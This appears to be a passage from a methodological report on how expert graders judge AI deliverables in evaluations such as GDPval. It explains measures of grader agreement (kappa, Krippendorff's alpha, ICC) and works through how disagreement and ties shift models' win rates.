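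A good grader has to give different scores to work of different quality and similar scores to the same work on different occasions. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, combined these two requirements in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index:

CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

For numerical scores, discrimination can be measured as the variance between scores for different deliverables, and inconsistency as the variance between repeated scores for the same deliverable. Both are mean squares, the measure of variance used in standard statistical tests for differences between groups. In the example below, three graders each score three reports twice on a ten-point scale (own example).

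| Grader | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning and consistent | 3, 4 | 6, 6 | 9, 8 | 37.5 |
| Erratic | 3, 8 | 6, 9 | 9, 4 | 0.2 |
| Scores everything alike | 6, 6 | 6, 7 | 6, 6 | 1.0 |

A grader who gives every report the same score is at least as consistent as a discerning one but can't tell the reports apart. The index needs no answer key, so it suits work such as legal memos. But a high value doesn't prove that the grader is right, because someone who scored every report strictly by length would also do very well.

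An evaluator could apply the same idea to pairwise comparisons by showing graders some pairs twice, with the order swapped the second time, and including a few pairs with a known winner. GDPval's figure measures agreement between different graders, so it doesn't show whether any one of them would give the same verdict again.

Results from the index also cast doubt on using experience as a test of expertise. In the first of two studies in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The groups' index scores did not differ significantly, and the scores were not related to flight experience. If the index is a good measure, flying more doesn't make people better at this judgement. But the index may have failed to detect that the qualified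 pilots were better. The result at least suggests that evaluators should test graders' judgement instead of inferring it from their years in the job.

### Graders who recognise the model

Even without labels, GDPval's graders may have recognised some models by their style. Before Patwardhan and colleagues improved their instructions to GPT-5, more than half of the PDFs the model produced contained stray black squares. A grader who had seen a few of these files could probably guess which model had produced the next one. Removing the squares to disguise the model would also have removed a defect that graders should penalise.

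Graders who have seen more AI output probably recognise it more often. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five frequent users identified AI-written articles very accurately, while non-experts did about as well as chance.

Professional knowledge alone seems to help much less. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 45 licensed mental health clinicians could not tell AI advice from experts' advice. In another, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Eight spine surgery faculty members and fellows could not tell who had written applicants' personal statements, although that is too small a group to generalize from. Graders who start out like these clinicians may become more like the frequent ChatGPT users after judging dozens of model deliverables.

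Graders' ability to recognise AI writing matters only if it changes their verdicts. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, specialists were much less likely to choose an instructed model's passage if an AI detector had rated it as machine-written. This link was far weaker among general readers. The specialists may have recognised the AI and marked it down for that reason, or they may have disliked the passages because they had more clichés, which a good editor would dislike in anyone's work. Features of style, mainly clichés, accounted for about 16% of the link, and the rest is unexplained.

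Graders who recognise a model's work and mark it down could noticeably lower its win rate. Suppose there are no ties, graders recognise the model in 40% of comparisons and, when they do, they reject a fifth of the model's deliverables they would otherwise have preferred. A model that should win 50% of its comparisons would then win 46%. Evaluators could check for this by asking graders, after each verdict, which deliverable they think came from a model. The answers would need careful interpretation, since a grader might guess "model" because the work is bad.

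### Graders whose own work is weaker

As models improve, graders increasingly have to judge work that is better than their own. They may still judge it well, because people can often recognise quality they could not produce. The 28 specialists in the fiction study also wrote the human passages, though they never judged their own. They preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to their peers' in an estimated 58% of comparisons for writing quality and 74% for style, so they were apparently willing to credit a model with writing better than people with the same training. They also agreed with each other more about quality than they had when judging the instructed models.

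Quality is harder to judge when it isn't visible on the page. A reader can notice an awkward sentence, but finding a mistake in a financial model may require rebuilding part of it. Patwardhan and colleagues report that professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task in the gold subset, while graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded one, about a quarter as long (own calculation). That is enough time to check key figures, but often not to redo the analysis.

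A grader who knows less than the model may prefer a polished report because they miss its hidden error, or reject a correct one because they haven't heard of the recent court ruling it relies on. The accountants in Mercor's study averaged only 37% on month-end closes, so some of them might well have struggled to pick the correct table without an answer key. For work like this, evaluators may need a verified solution or more specialised graders. Adding more graders with the same gaps in their knowledge would not help much.

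### Authors who judge attempts at their own question

One way to find knowledgeable graders is to recruit people who have already answered the question the AI was given. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research question of each paper, six days and $3,000 in model credits. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for a top conference, giving one a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject") on a six-point scale.

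These reviewers had spent months on the same questions and could examine the agent's choices closely. Ordinary conference reviewing is a weak alternative. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

But the reviewers also had reasons to be harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. They also co-wrote the study that reported the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that some of the study's core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence.

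The rejections are still believable, because some of the evidence doesn't depend on the authors' taste. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. A separate AI reviewer, which was given only the finished paper and a review form, never recommended acceptance either and raised many of the same criticisms. However, it mostly returned "Weak Reject", a milder verdict than the authors'. The authors may have understood the problems better or may have been biased, and the study can't show which.

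Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI reviewer may have recognised bad papers or may simply have rejected everything. Both papers were bad, so the result cannot show whether the reviewer could tell good papers from bad. A fairer test of both the authors and the AI reviewer would include unlabelled attempts at the same question by another human team. If the authors rejected those too, attachment to their own approach would be a more plausible explanation for their rejections.

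### Specialists or the people who will use the work?

The case for specialist graders is strongest when mistakes are serious and hard to see. A client may be happy with a clearly written contract that a court would not enforce. Translation research suggests that non-experts can also miss subtle differences in quality, which makes machine translation look closer to human translation than it is. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) identifies three issues as particularly important for claims of parity: the choice of raters, the context they see, and the quality of the human translations.

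But much professional work is for people outside the profession. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used 131 lay judges as well as 28 expert writers because experts don't always represent the people who buy books. The same applies to some office work. A new employee at the Hawaiian golf club may be better than a concierge with 14 years' experience at judging whether the booking procedure is easy to follow, because the concierge already knows the steps. In PRBench, 47% of the legal questions are ones a non-expert would ask, so a lawyer might approve an answer that the person asking could not understand.

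Evaluators can use different groups to grade different qualities. Specialists could judge whether a deliverable is correct and safe to use, and its intended users could judge whether it is clear and helpful. Reporting the two results separately would be better than averaging them, because clients might rate a model's legal work highly while lawyers rate it poorly. An average would hide this disagreement, which a firm would need to know about before sending the work straight to clients.

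### What to disclose about graders

Evaluators should report the number, qualifications and recruitment of their graders separately from those of task writers. McCaslin and colleagues already ask for these details about performers in their standard. Evaluators should also state how many comparisons each grader judged, because a thousand verdicts from five people depend much more on individual tastes than a thousand from two hundred.

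Readers also need to know what the graders knew and what interests they had, including whether they could see the source of a deliverable, had written the task or a competing answer, or worked for the organisation publishing the result. Kirgis and colleagues are unusually open about this. They name the reviewers and publish their reviews. Before running the experiments, they also recorded predictions from twelve collaborators, whose median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30%.

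An evaluation should also include evidence that its graders are competent. The most useful figures would be how often they found planted errors, how often they gave the same verdict when grading the same work again, and how often they correctly guessed which deliverable came from a model. Even publishing the graders' entry requirements would improve GDPval, which documents the four-year experience minimum and the quiz only for the people who wrote the tasks.

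## How much do expert graders disagree, and how is it measured?

Even well-qualified graders disagree about the same work. The measured level of disagreement depends on the statistic, since two graders can give the same verdict 80% of the time and still agree no more often than they would by chance. Evaluators mostly use four measures: percentage agreement, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC).

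### Percentage agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. With three or more graders, researchers usually average this figure across all pairs of graders.

This number means little until one knows how often the graders would agree by guessing. Suppose there are no ties, and two graders each choose the model's deliverable with probability *p* without looking at the work. They agree if both choose the model or both choose the professional, so the probability of agreement is

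p² + (1 − p)²

Two graders who choose independently would agree 50% of the time by chance if each prefers the model's work half the time, but 82% of the time if each prefers it only 10% of the time, because both would usually choose the professional's work.

Chance may explain part of GDPval's higher agreement about weak models. If two graders each picked GPT-4o as the winner at random 12.5% of the time, matching its win rate, they would agree about 78% of the time (own calculation, ignoring ties). That is more than the 70.8% that Patwardhan and colleagues found across all attempts. Weak models may well be easier to judge, but graders would have agreed more about them even if they had judged them no better than other models.

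Percentage agreement looks even better if near misses count. In *TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026), four reviewers, not described as experts, scored computer-generated designs for a phone stand and a beam from 1 to 5 on how far they branched like a tree. On the beams, pairs of reviewers came within one point of each other 80% to 98% of the time, depending on the pair, but gave exactly the same score only 40% to 46% of the time. Two people picking scores at random would come within one point 52% of the time if they used all five scores equally, and 78% if they used only the middle three equally (own calculation).

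### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two graders for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected if each grader gave verdicts at random, but used each verdict as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Below, two graders judge 100 comparisons for each of two models (own example).

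| | Evenly matched model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the model's work | 40 | 0 |
| Both prefer the professional's work | 40 | 80 |
| Only the first grader prefers the model's work | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second grader prefers the model's work | 10 | 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

Each grader preferred ten of the weak model's deliverables to the professional's, but the two graders never preferred the same one. Their 80% agreement comes entirely from cases where both preferred the professional's work.

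Corrected for chance, GDPval's 71% agreement at a win rate of 50% becomes (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.42. This is our own calculation, and it assumes no ties. If a fifth of verdicts were ties and the rest split evenly, chance agreement under GDPval's half-credit rule would be 52%, and the corrected value would fall to about 0.39.

A weighted kappa could handle GDPval's ties because it gives partial credit for partial disagreement, both in the observed agreement and in the agreement expected by chance. With linear weights, it gives half credit when one grader picks a winner and the other calls a tie, as GDPval's own formula does. GDPval could therefore have reported a chance-corrected figure alongside its 70.8% agreement rate.

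### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, even if some of them skip some of the items, and with scores as well as categories. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

*D_o* is the observed disagreement, and *D_e* is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled among the deliverables. For categories, disagreement is the share of pairs of verdicts that differ. For scores, it is usually the squared difference, so large gaps count much more than small ones.

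Suppose three graders judge four attempts by a model, with no ties. They unanimously prefer the model on one attempt and the professional on another, and they split two to one on the other two, once in each direction. On a split attempt, two of the three pairs of graders disagree, so the average disagreement over the four attempts is (0 + 0 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.33. There are 12 verdicts, six for each side, so two drawn at random differ with probability 6/11, or 0.55. Alpha is 1 − 0.33/0.55, or about 0.39, although the percentage agreement is 67% (own example).

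The two measures can rank the same questions differently. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) asked experts in fields such as psychology and communication to judge conversations between AI models and simulated users. For four of the behaviours tested, four or five experts judged the same nine conversations, marking each as pass, fail or borderline. The last column is our own calculation from the other two.

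| Behaviour | Percentage agreement | Alpha | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a learner reason through a problem in stages | 44.4% | 0.12 | 37% |
| Corrects a false sense of intimacy with the AI | 73.3% | 0.52 | 44% |
| Suggests breaks or limits to the conversation | 70.4% | 0.54 | 36% |
| Encourages real-world social connection | 70.0% | 0.50 | 40% |

The experts agreed most often about false intimacy, but their agreement on breaks was slightly higher after correcting for chance. Their verdicts on false intimacy were evidently more lopsided, which makes chance agreement more likely. With only nine conversations per behaviour and no confidence intervals, the order of the top three isn't very reliable. The figure for helping learners is more informative because it is far below the others on both measures.

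When one verdict is rare, a few disagreements can sharply lower chance-corrected measures such as alpha and kappa. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), two experts labelled the news sources that AI models cited, noting among other things whether a state controlled the outlet. Alpha for that label was 0.93 on one set of about 230 sources and 0.69 on another of about 150, few of which had the label. A hypothetical example, not using the study's counts, shows how few cases can cause a drop of that size. If two experts both flag 6 of 150 sources, alpha is 0.92 when they disagree about one other source and 0.69 when they disagree about five others, even though they still agree on 97% of sources in the second case. Readers therefore need the percentage agreement and the frequency of each verdict as well as the corrected figure.

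### The intraclass correlation

The ICC is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the deliverables:

ICC = V_d / (V_d + V_g + V_e)

*V_d* is the variance between deliverables, *V_g* is the variance between graders, some of whom are persistently harsher than others, and *V_e* is the remaining noise. This version of the ICC, known as ICC(2,1), measures the reliability of a single grader's score and counts a harsh grader's lower scores as disagreement.

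The same gap between graders can produce very different ICCs, depending on how much the reports vary. Suppose one grader gives three reports 60, 70 and 80 points, and another always scores ten points higher, giving them 70, 80 and 90. The variance between reports is 100, the variance between graders is 50 and there is no other noise, so the ICC is 100/150, or 0.67. If the reports are more alike, and the scores are 68, 70 and 72 from the first grader and 78, 80 and 82 from the second, the graders still differ by ten points. But the variance between reports is only 4, so the ICC drops to 4/54, or 0.07 (own examples).

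An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) depends on both the graders and the work they graded. An evaluator could raise it by adding a few terrible deliverables, even if the graders did not improve.

In *MedSkillAudit*, Hou, Lao and colleagues (2026) used the ICC to measure how closely experts agreed on the quality of 75 "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that an AI agent can load to do medical research. Two medical experts tried each package, scored its quality from 0 to 100 and put it in one of four categories, from ready for release to reject. The ICC was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.49). The scores differed by 13.8 points on average and by 50.6 at most. The limited-release category covers only 75 to 84 points, so a typical difference could easily change the recommendation. The experts chose the same category for 37% of packages and were at least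 two categories apart on a quarter of them.

Hou and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to the lack of a prior session for the experts to align their standards. A change of grader may also have contributed. "Expert 1" was two people, one who rated the first 45 packages and another who rated the last 30. The experts disagreed about the category of 44% of the first group and 93% of the second (own calculation, assuming that the numbering follows the subject categories, as the published examples suggest). The last 30 packages were also of a different kind, mostly tools for academic writing and miscellaneous tasks, so it's unclear whether the new grader or the new material caused the jump.

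### How much experts disagreed in recent studies

Google researchers found more agreement when experts assessed people's teamwork. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) asked two education specialists to read conversations in which people aged 18 to 25 worked on a task with AI teammates. The specialists decided whether each conversation gave enough evidence of conflict resolution or project management and, if so, scored the person from 1 to 4. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of aligning their standards. The specialists were rating people, not AI, but their disagreement shows how hard it is to score a complex skill consistently.

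The table sets these results beside the others, including some much higher ones.

| Study | What graders judged | Graders | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Overall quality of lung-cancer analyses, 1 to 7 | 2 experts | ICC | −0.15 |
| Hou and colleagues | Release category of medical AI skills | 2 experts | Weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| Hou and colleagues | Overall quality of medical AI skills, 0 to 100 | 2 experts | ICC | 0.30 |
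| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Four behaviours of AI models in conversation | 4 or 5 experts | Alpha | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| Stewart and colleagues | Tree-like branching of designs, 1 to 5 | 4 reviewers | Kappa for each pair | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which deliverable is better | 3 experts per attempt | Kappa, own conversion | About 0.42 |
| Globerson and colleagues | Two teamwork skills | 2 experts | Kappa | 0.45 to 0.64 |
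| Goldfarb and colleagues | Direction of an answer's political lean | 2 experts | Alpha | 0.65 to 0.68 |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | Whether an answer is politically neutral | 2 experts | Alpha | 0.72 to 0.79 |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | Type of news source, six categories | 2 experts | Alpha | 0.82 to 0.83 |

The order is only a rough guide because the studies used different statistics and scales. Most also had only two graders per item, so one unusual grader could have changed the result considerably. Goldfarb and colleagues aimed for an alpha of at least 0.67, following Krippendorff's guidance, and revised their standards when experts fell short. Most of the team works for Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations of this kind and benefits from showing that experts can agree.

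### Judging research

The negative value in the table comes from a small study of research quality, *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models to plan and carry out an analysis of public gene-activity data that might predict which lung-cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Some attempts used a package of medical research skills, and two experts scored all 21 resulting analyses without knowing which ones had used it. AIPOCH, the company behind the study, also employs several of the people behind *MedSkillAudit*, so the two results are not independent evidence.

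The experts' overall scores differed by 0.67 points on average on a seven-point scale. The analyses made with the skills scored only 0.39 points higher on average than the others. Yao and colleagues conclude that the effect was smaller than the noise in the ratings, but this comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because 0.67 is the typical disagreement about one analysis, while 0.39 is a difference between averages over 12 and 9 analyses, in which some of the noise cancels out. The confidence interval for the difference, from −0.04 to 0.90, is a better guide. It narrowly includes zero, so the skills may have had no effect on overall quality.

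The ICC of −0.15 is an estimate calculated from the scores. The true ICC is a share of variance and can't be negative, but an estimate can fall below zero by chance if the analyses are of similar quality and the experts disagree a lot, especially in a small sample. Scores for methodological quality, which covers study design and validation, among other things, had an ICC of 0.02. Neither value proves that the experts were guessing, because 21 analyses of similar quality gave them little opportunity to demonstrate agreement.

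Agreement is also modest in larger samples of research judgements. Among scientists who assessed points from peer reviews, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28. The results from the two NeurIPS committees imply an acceptance rate of about 25% and a kappa of about 0.33 (own calculation from rounded figures). Whole committees made those decisions, so a single reviewer would presumably be less reliable.

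### Narrow questions and clear differences

Experts seem to agree more when the question is narrow. Alpha was above 0.8 when they judged whether a source was a scholarly article or a newspaper, which depends little on taste. To give an overall score from 0 to 100, each expert must decide how much accuracy, clarity and completeness matter, and two experts may weigh them differently even if they notice the same strengths and faults. GDPval's graders must also weigh these qualities themselves when they choose the better of two deliverables.

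The table alone can't establish this, because the studies with narrow questions also had more carefully prepared instructions. For political neutrality, Goldfarb and colleagues gave experts a flowchart for classifying the user's request and then applying the rules for that type of request. Hou and colleagues provided detailed scoring criteria but didn't hold a session to align the experts' standards. Either the question or the preparation could explain much of the difference in agreement.

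Even a question that sounds narrow can contain a term that experts understand differently, and they will keep disagreeing however carefully they read the conversation. In ImpactBench, reviewers asked where support for a learner's reasoning ends and simple step-by-step instruction begins, and alpha for that behaviour was only 0.12. They also asked whether "real-world" social connection includes talking to people online.

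Agreement also depends on how much the deliverables differ in quality. Suppose each grader perceives the true difference plus a random error and picks the deliverable that seems better. The table shows how often two such graders would agree (own calculation, assuming independent, normally distributed errors and no ties).

| True difference, relative to the standard deviation of a grader's error | Chance that one grader picks the better deliverable | Agreement between two graders |
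|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 60% | 52% |
| Equal | 84% | 73% |
| Twice as large | 98% | 96% |

The graders are equally careful in all three rows. Only the difference in quality changes, yet agreement rises from barely above chance to almost perfect. As models approach parity with human experts, more of GDPval's comparisons probably resemble the first row.

The studies show some signs of this effect. The four reviewers in *TO-Agents* answered the same question about phone stands and beams. Kappa reached 0.58 for some pairs of reviewers on the phone stands but never exceeded 0.32 on the beams, which Stewart and colleagues consider harder to judge. In *MedSkillAudit*, the experts disagreed about the release category of only 1 of 15 packages for designing research protocols. All 15 scored well, averaging between 80 and 91, so the experts had little reason to put any of them in the bottom two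 categories. An ICC for these 15 packages alone could still have been low, because their scores were so similar.

### Averaging several graders

An evaluator who can't make individual graders more reliable can average several of them. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* graders when a single grader's reliability is ρ:

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula follows from the definition of the ICC. Averaging *k* graders' scores divides the variance from their errors by *k* but leaves the real differences between deliverables unchanged. If real differences make up a share ρ of the variance and errors make up 1 − ρ, the reliability of the average is ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which simplifies to the formula above.

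With the ICC of 0.30 from *MedSkillAudit*, reliability would rise as follows (own calculation).

| Graders | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes about ten graders, and the first few raise it the most. But that estimate is very uncertain. Five graders would be enough at the upper end of the study's confidence interval, an ICC of 0.49, while 46 would be needed at the lower end, 0.08. The "consensus" scores that Hou and colleagues calculated by averaging two experts have an estimated reliability of only 0.46, so they are a poor standard for judging other scores.

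The formula applies only if the graders are interchangeable and make independent errors, so averaging can't remove mistakes they share. If their scores are uncorrelated, reliability is zero, and adding more graders doesn't raise it.

GDPval's chance-corrected agreement of 0.42 roughly equals a single grader's reliability if there are only two possible verdicts and both are equally common. On that assumption, the average of its three graders per attempt has a reliability of about 0.68. Getting above 0.80 would take six graders per attempt, each spending over an hour on the comparison (own calculation).

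## What does disagreement do to a win rate?

Disagreement between graders affects a win rate in two ways. It widens the margin of error, because other graders would have reached somewhat different verdicts, but collecting more verdicts narrows that margin. It can also shift the win rate itself, and more verdicts of the same kind don't correct the shift, because a grader who overlooks the better deliverable one time in six will keep doing so at the same rate over a thousand comparisons.

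### Why mistakes pull the result towards 50%

Suppose one deliverable in every comparison really is better, and the model's is the better one in a share *w* of comparisons. Each grader picks the worse deliverable with probability *e*, whether it came from the model or the professional. Graders then choose the model's work either because it is better and they notice, which happens in a share *w*(1 − *e*) of comparisons, or because it is worse and they make a mistake, which happens in (1 − *w*)*e*. Adding the two gives

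observed win rate = e + (1 − 2e)w

If the model's work is better in 80 of 100 comparisons and graders err 10% of the time, they count 8 of its wins as losses and 2 of its losses as wins, so the observed win rate is 74%. Mistakes lower the score of a model that is ahead, because it has more wins than losses to miscount, and raise the score of one that is behind for the opposite reason. Only a model at exactly 50% keeps its true score. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows that mistakes multiply the model's distance from 50% by 1 − 2*e*.

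Nobody can observe *e* directly without knowing which deliverable is better, but agreement between graders gives an estimate. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is *A* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*². Solving for the error rate gives

1 − 2e = √(2A − 1)

For GDPval's agreement of about 71%, the square root is 0.648 and *e* is about 0.176. An observed win rate of 70% is 20 points above parity. Dividing 20 by 0.648 gives about 31, so the model's work would really be better in about 81% of comparisons. Even a model that was always better could not score above about 82%, and one that was always worse could not score below about 18%. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of agreement. These are this report's own calculations, and they assume no ties and independent mistakes.

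| Agreement between two graders | Error rate | Possible range of observed win rates | What an observed 70% would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3% | 5% to 95% | 72% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 11% to 89% | 76% |
| 71% | 17.6% | 18% to 82% | 81% |
| 65% | 22.6% | 23% to 77% | 87% |
| 60% | 27.6% | 28% to 72% | 95% |

The same thing happens when researchers score software against human labels. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) calculates how a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that is right 99% of the time would score against fallible raters. Against single raters who mislabelled 20% of the positive items and 30% of the negative ones, it would score 74%. Against raters with a kappa of 0.41, about the same as GDPval's graders, it would score 81%. Even at a kappa of 0.82, which few of the expert studies reach, it would score only 94%.

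### Testing the formula on GDPval

GDPval's graders can't have had the same error rate in every comparison, because GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, below the floor of 18%. The formula would turn that figure into a true win rate of about −8%. Ties don't explain the low figure. The 12.5% probably counts ties as successes, in which case GPT-4o had even fewer clear wins. If it counts only clear wins, half credit for ties would raise GPT-4o to the floor only if about a tenth of its comparisons were ties, and GPT-5's tie rate was only 3.3% (own calculation).

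A constant error rate also implies the same agreement for every model, but Patwardhan and colleagues found higher agreement on the less capable models.

The most likely explanation is that graders make most of their mistakes in close comparisons. Some comparisons are not close, such as when a model omits a deliverable, uses the wrong file format or produces an unusable file. In the ICLR version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons into types of failure. These three types together affected about 13% of all samples for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12% for Grok 4, but only about 3% for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 (summed here from the published shares).

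A model of graders that allows for this would let the difference in quality vary from task to task along a bell curve and have each grader perceive it with a random error. If *r* is the share of the variation in perceived differences that is real, then

observed win rate = Φ(√r × Φ⁻¹(w))

where Φ converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. Agreement of 71% at parity corresponds to an *r* of about 0.61. That is higher than GDPval's chance-corrected agreement of 0.42 because it describes what graders perceive before they reduce it to a choice of winner. The two assumptions lead to quite different corrections (own calculation, no ties).

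| Observed win rate | True win rate if errors are equally common everywhere | True win rate if errors are concentrated in close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | Impossible | 7% |
| 30% | 19% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 63% |
| 70% | 81% | 75% |
| 85% | Impossible | 91% |

The bell curve fits GPT-4o's result and has no floor or ceiling, but it is an assumption. It gives a correction of 5 points at 70%, rather than 11. Both calculations use GDPval's average agreement, so disagreement may pull the scores of the models closest to parity more strongly than the table suggests.

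The second look at GPT-5's losses doesn't help to choose between the two assumptions. If 29% of pairs of graders disagree, the original grader preferred the professional and the new one preferred the model in half of those pairs, or 14.5% of the total. GPT-5 lost 61.2% of its comparisons, so new graders should overturn 14.5 / 61.2, or about 24%, of its losses. They overturned 23%. Any pattern of mistakes with 71% agreement would give the same prediction.

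If graders err equally often everywhere, the second grader would have corrected the first in only about a third of those reversals and been wrong in the rest. Under that assumption, GPT-5's work was really better in about 33% of all comparisons. One vote for each side gives no evidence about whose work was better, so the same 33% would apply to the reversals (own calculation).

### Mistakes or differences of opinion?

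The argument so far has treated disagreement as error, but it might reflect legitimate differences of opinion between professionals. In that case, the observed win rate needs no correction. Suppose that on every task 70% of lawyers would prefer the model's memo and 30% the human one. A 70% win rate accurately measures that preference, and the corrected figure of 81% wouldn't correspond to any real quantity.

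Resnick and colleagues base their advice on this distinction. When there is no objective answer, they recommend scoring a system against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. They prove that this average is an unbiased estimate of how well the system satisfies a randomly chosen person. They also recommend this method when an objective answer exists but a mistake on an obvious case does more harm than one on a borderline case. They conclude that if neither condition holds and nobody has the true answers, no method of scoring against human labels is theoretically justified.

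GDPval's comparisons mix questions of fact, such as whether the totals in a spreadsheet reconcile, with questions that are largely a matter of taste, such as which brochure layout is best. The raw win rate is therefore a fairly good measure of how often a professional from the occupation would prefer the model's work. It is a poorer measure of how often the model's work is better, which is what headlines tend to be about.

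Taking the majority verdict of several graders helps only when they disagree because some of them made mistakes. If each grader had an error rate of 17.6%, the majority of three would be wrong about 8% of the time, and a model whose work was better in 81% of comparisons would score about 76%, instead of 70% with a single grader. If the disagreement is about taste, the majority vote distorts the win rate. A model whose work 60% of professionals prefer on every task scores 60% with individual verdicts, about 65% with the majority of three graders and close to 100% with a very large panel (own calculation), even though 40% of professionals would still prefer the human's work.

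Even where disagreement clearly comes from mistakes, a corrected win rate depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which human labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect classifier would score 90% against those labels, but so could one that is right only 80% of the time, if its mistakes included all of the human ones. Knowing how often the raters err is not enough to tell the two classifiers apart.

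In a comparison between a model and a professional, the corresponding risk is that graders make more mistakes in one direction than in the other. A model might write so fluently that graders miss its wrong figures, or graders might recognise its style and mark it down. Let *a* be the probability that a grader rejects the model's work when it is better, and *b* the probability that a grader prefers it when it is worse. The formula becomes

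observed win rate = b + (1 − a − b)w

and the pull is now towards *b* / (*a* + *b*) instead of 50%. If *a* is 24% and *b* is 9%, that point is about 27%, and a model that is truly level with the professionals would score 42.5%. With the two values swapped, it would score 57.5%. For this reason the corrected figures above are useful for showing how much disagreement could matter, but an evaluator shouldn't publish one as the model's real score.

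### Several ways to score 50%

A win rate of 50% with 71% agreement fits very different situations. The table shows three of them (own calculation, no ties).

| What graders do | Model's work better | No real difference | Professional's work better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss the better deliverable 17.6% of the time on every task | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Judge clear-cut tasks correctly and toss a coin on the rest | 21% | 58% | 21% |
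| Miss it 24% of the time if it is the model's and 9% if it is the professional's | 61% | 0% | 39% |

The middle row's 42% share of clear-cut tasks is calculated from the 71% agreement rate. Graders always agree on those tasks and agree half the time on the other 58%, which gives 71% agreement overall. In this row, "parity" means that the model and the professional usually do equally good work. In the row above, the two are never equally good, and a firm that switched to the model would get worse work on half its tasks.

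Those first two situations would produce the same pattern of verdicts from GDPval's three graders per attempt. With three graders and no ties, the pairwise agreement rate determines how often all three agree, which is about 56.5% of the time in both situations. Both situations are also symmetric between model and professional, so the unanimous verdicts split equally between the two.

Adding a fourth grader would help distinguish a constant error rate from a mixture of clear cases and coin tosses. All four graders would agree on about 46% of attempts if the error rate was constant and about 49% if the tasks were a mixture. Two-two splits would be more informative, since they would occur on about 13% of attempts with a constant error rate and 22% with a mixture (own calculation). A difference of that size would be visible with a fourth verdict on only a sample of the attempts.

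When the win rate is not 50%, verdicts from three graders can in principle be used to distinguish a constant error rate from the mixture. At a win rate of 70% and the same 71% agreement, all three graders would prefer the professional's work on about 11% of attempts with a constant error rate, but on only about 8% with the mixture (own calculation). OpenAI could check this for its own models by publishing how the three graders split on each attempt.

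Adding more graders would not show whether the disagreement came from mistakes or from taste. As a matter of taste, 82.4% of the profession might prefer the model's work on half the tasks, and 82.4% might prefer the human's on the other half. The verdicts would look the same as those of graders with a 17.6% error rate. To find out which, an evaluator would have to ask the graders for their reasons or include deliverables with planted errors.

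### How ties move the headline

Ties give the evaluator another choice to make. If graders call ties on a share *T* of comparisons and each tie earns a credit *t*, a model that wins exactly as often as it loses scores

1/2 + (t − 1/2)T

so a score of 50% means parity, regardless of the number of ties, only if a tie counts as half a win. OpenAI gave ties full credit in GPT-5.2 Thinking's headline score of 70.9%, and described the model as its first to perform "at or above a human expert level". That wording matches the way of counting, since a tie is "at" the expert's level.

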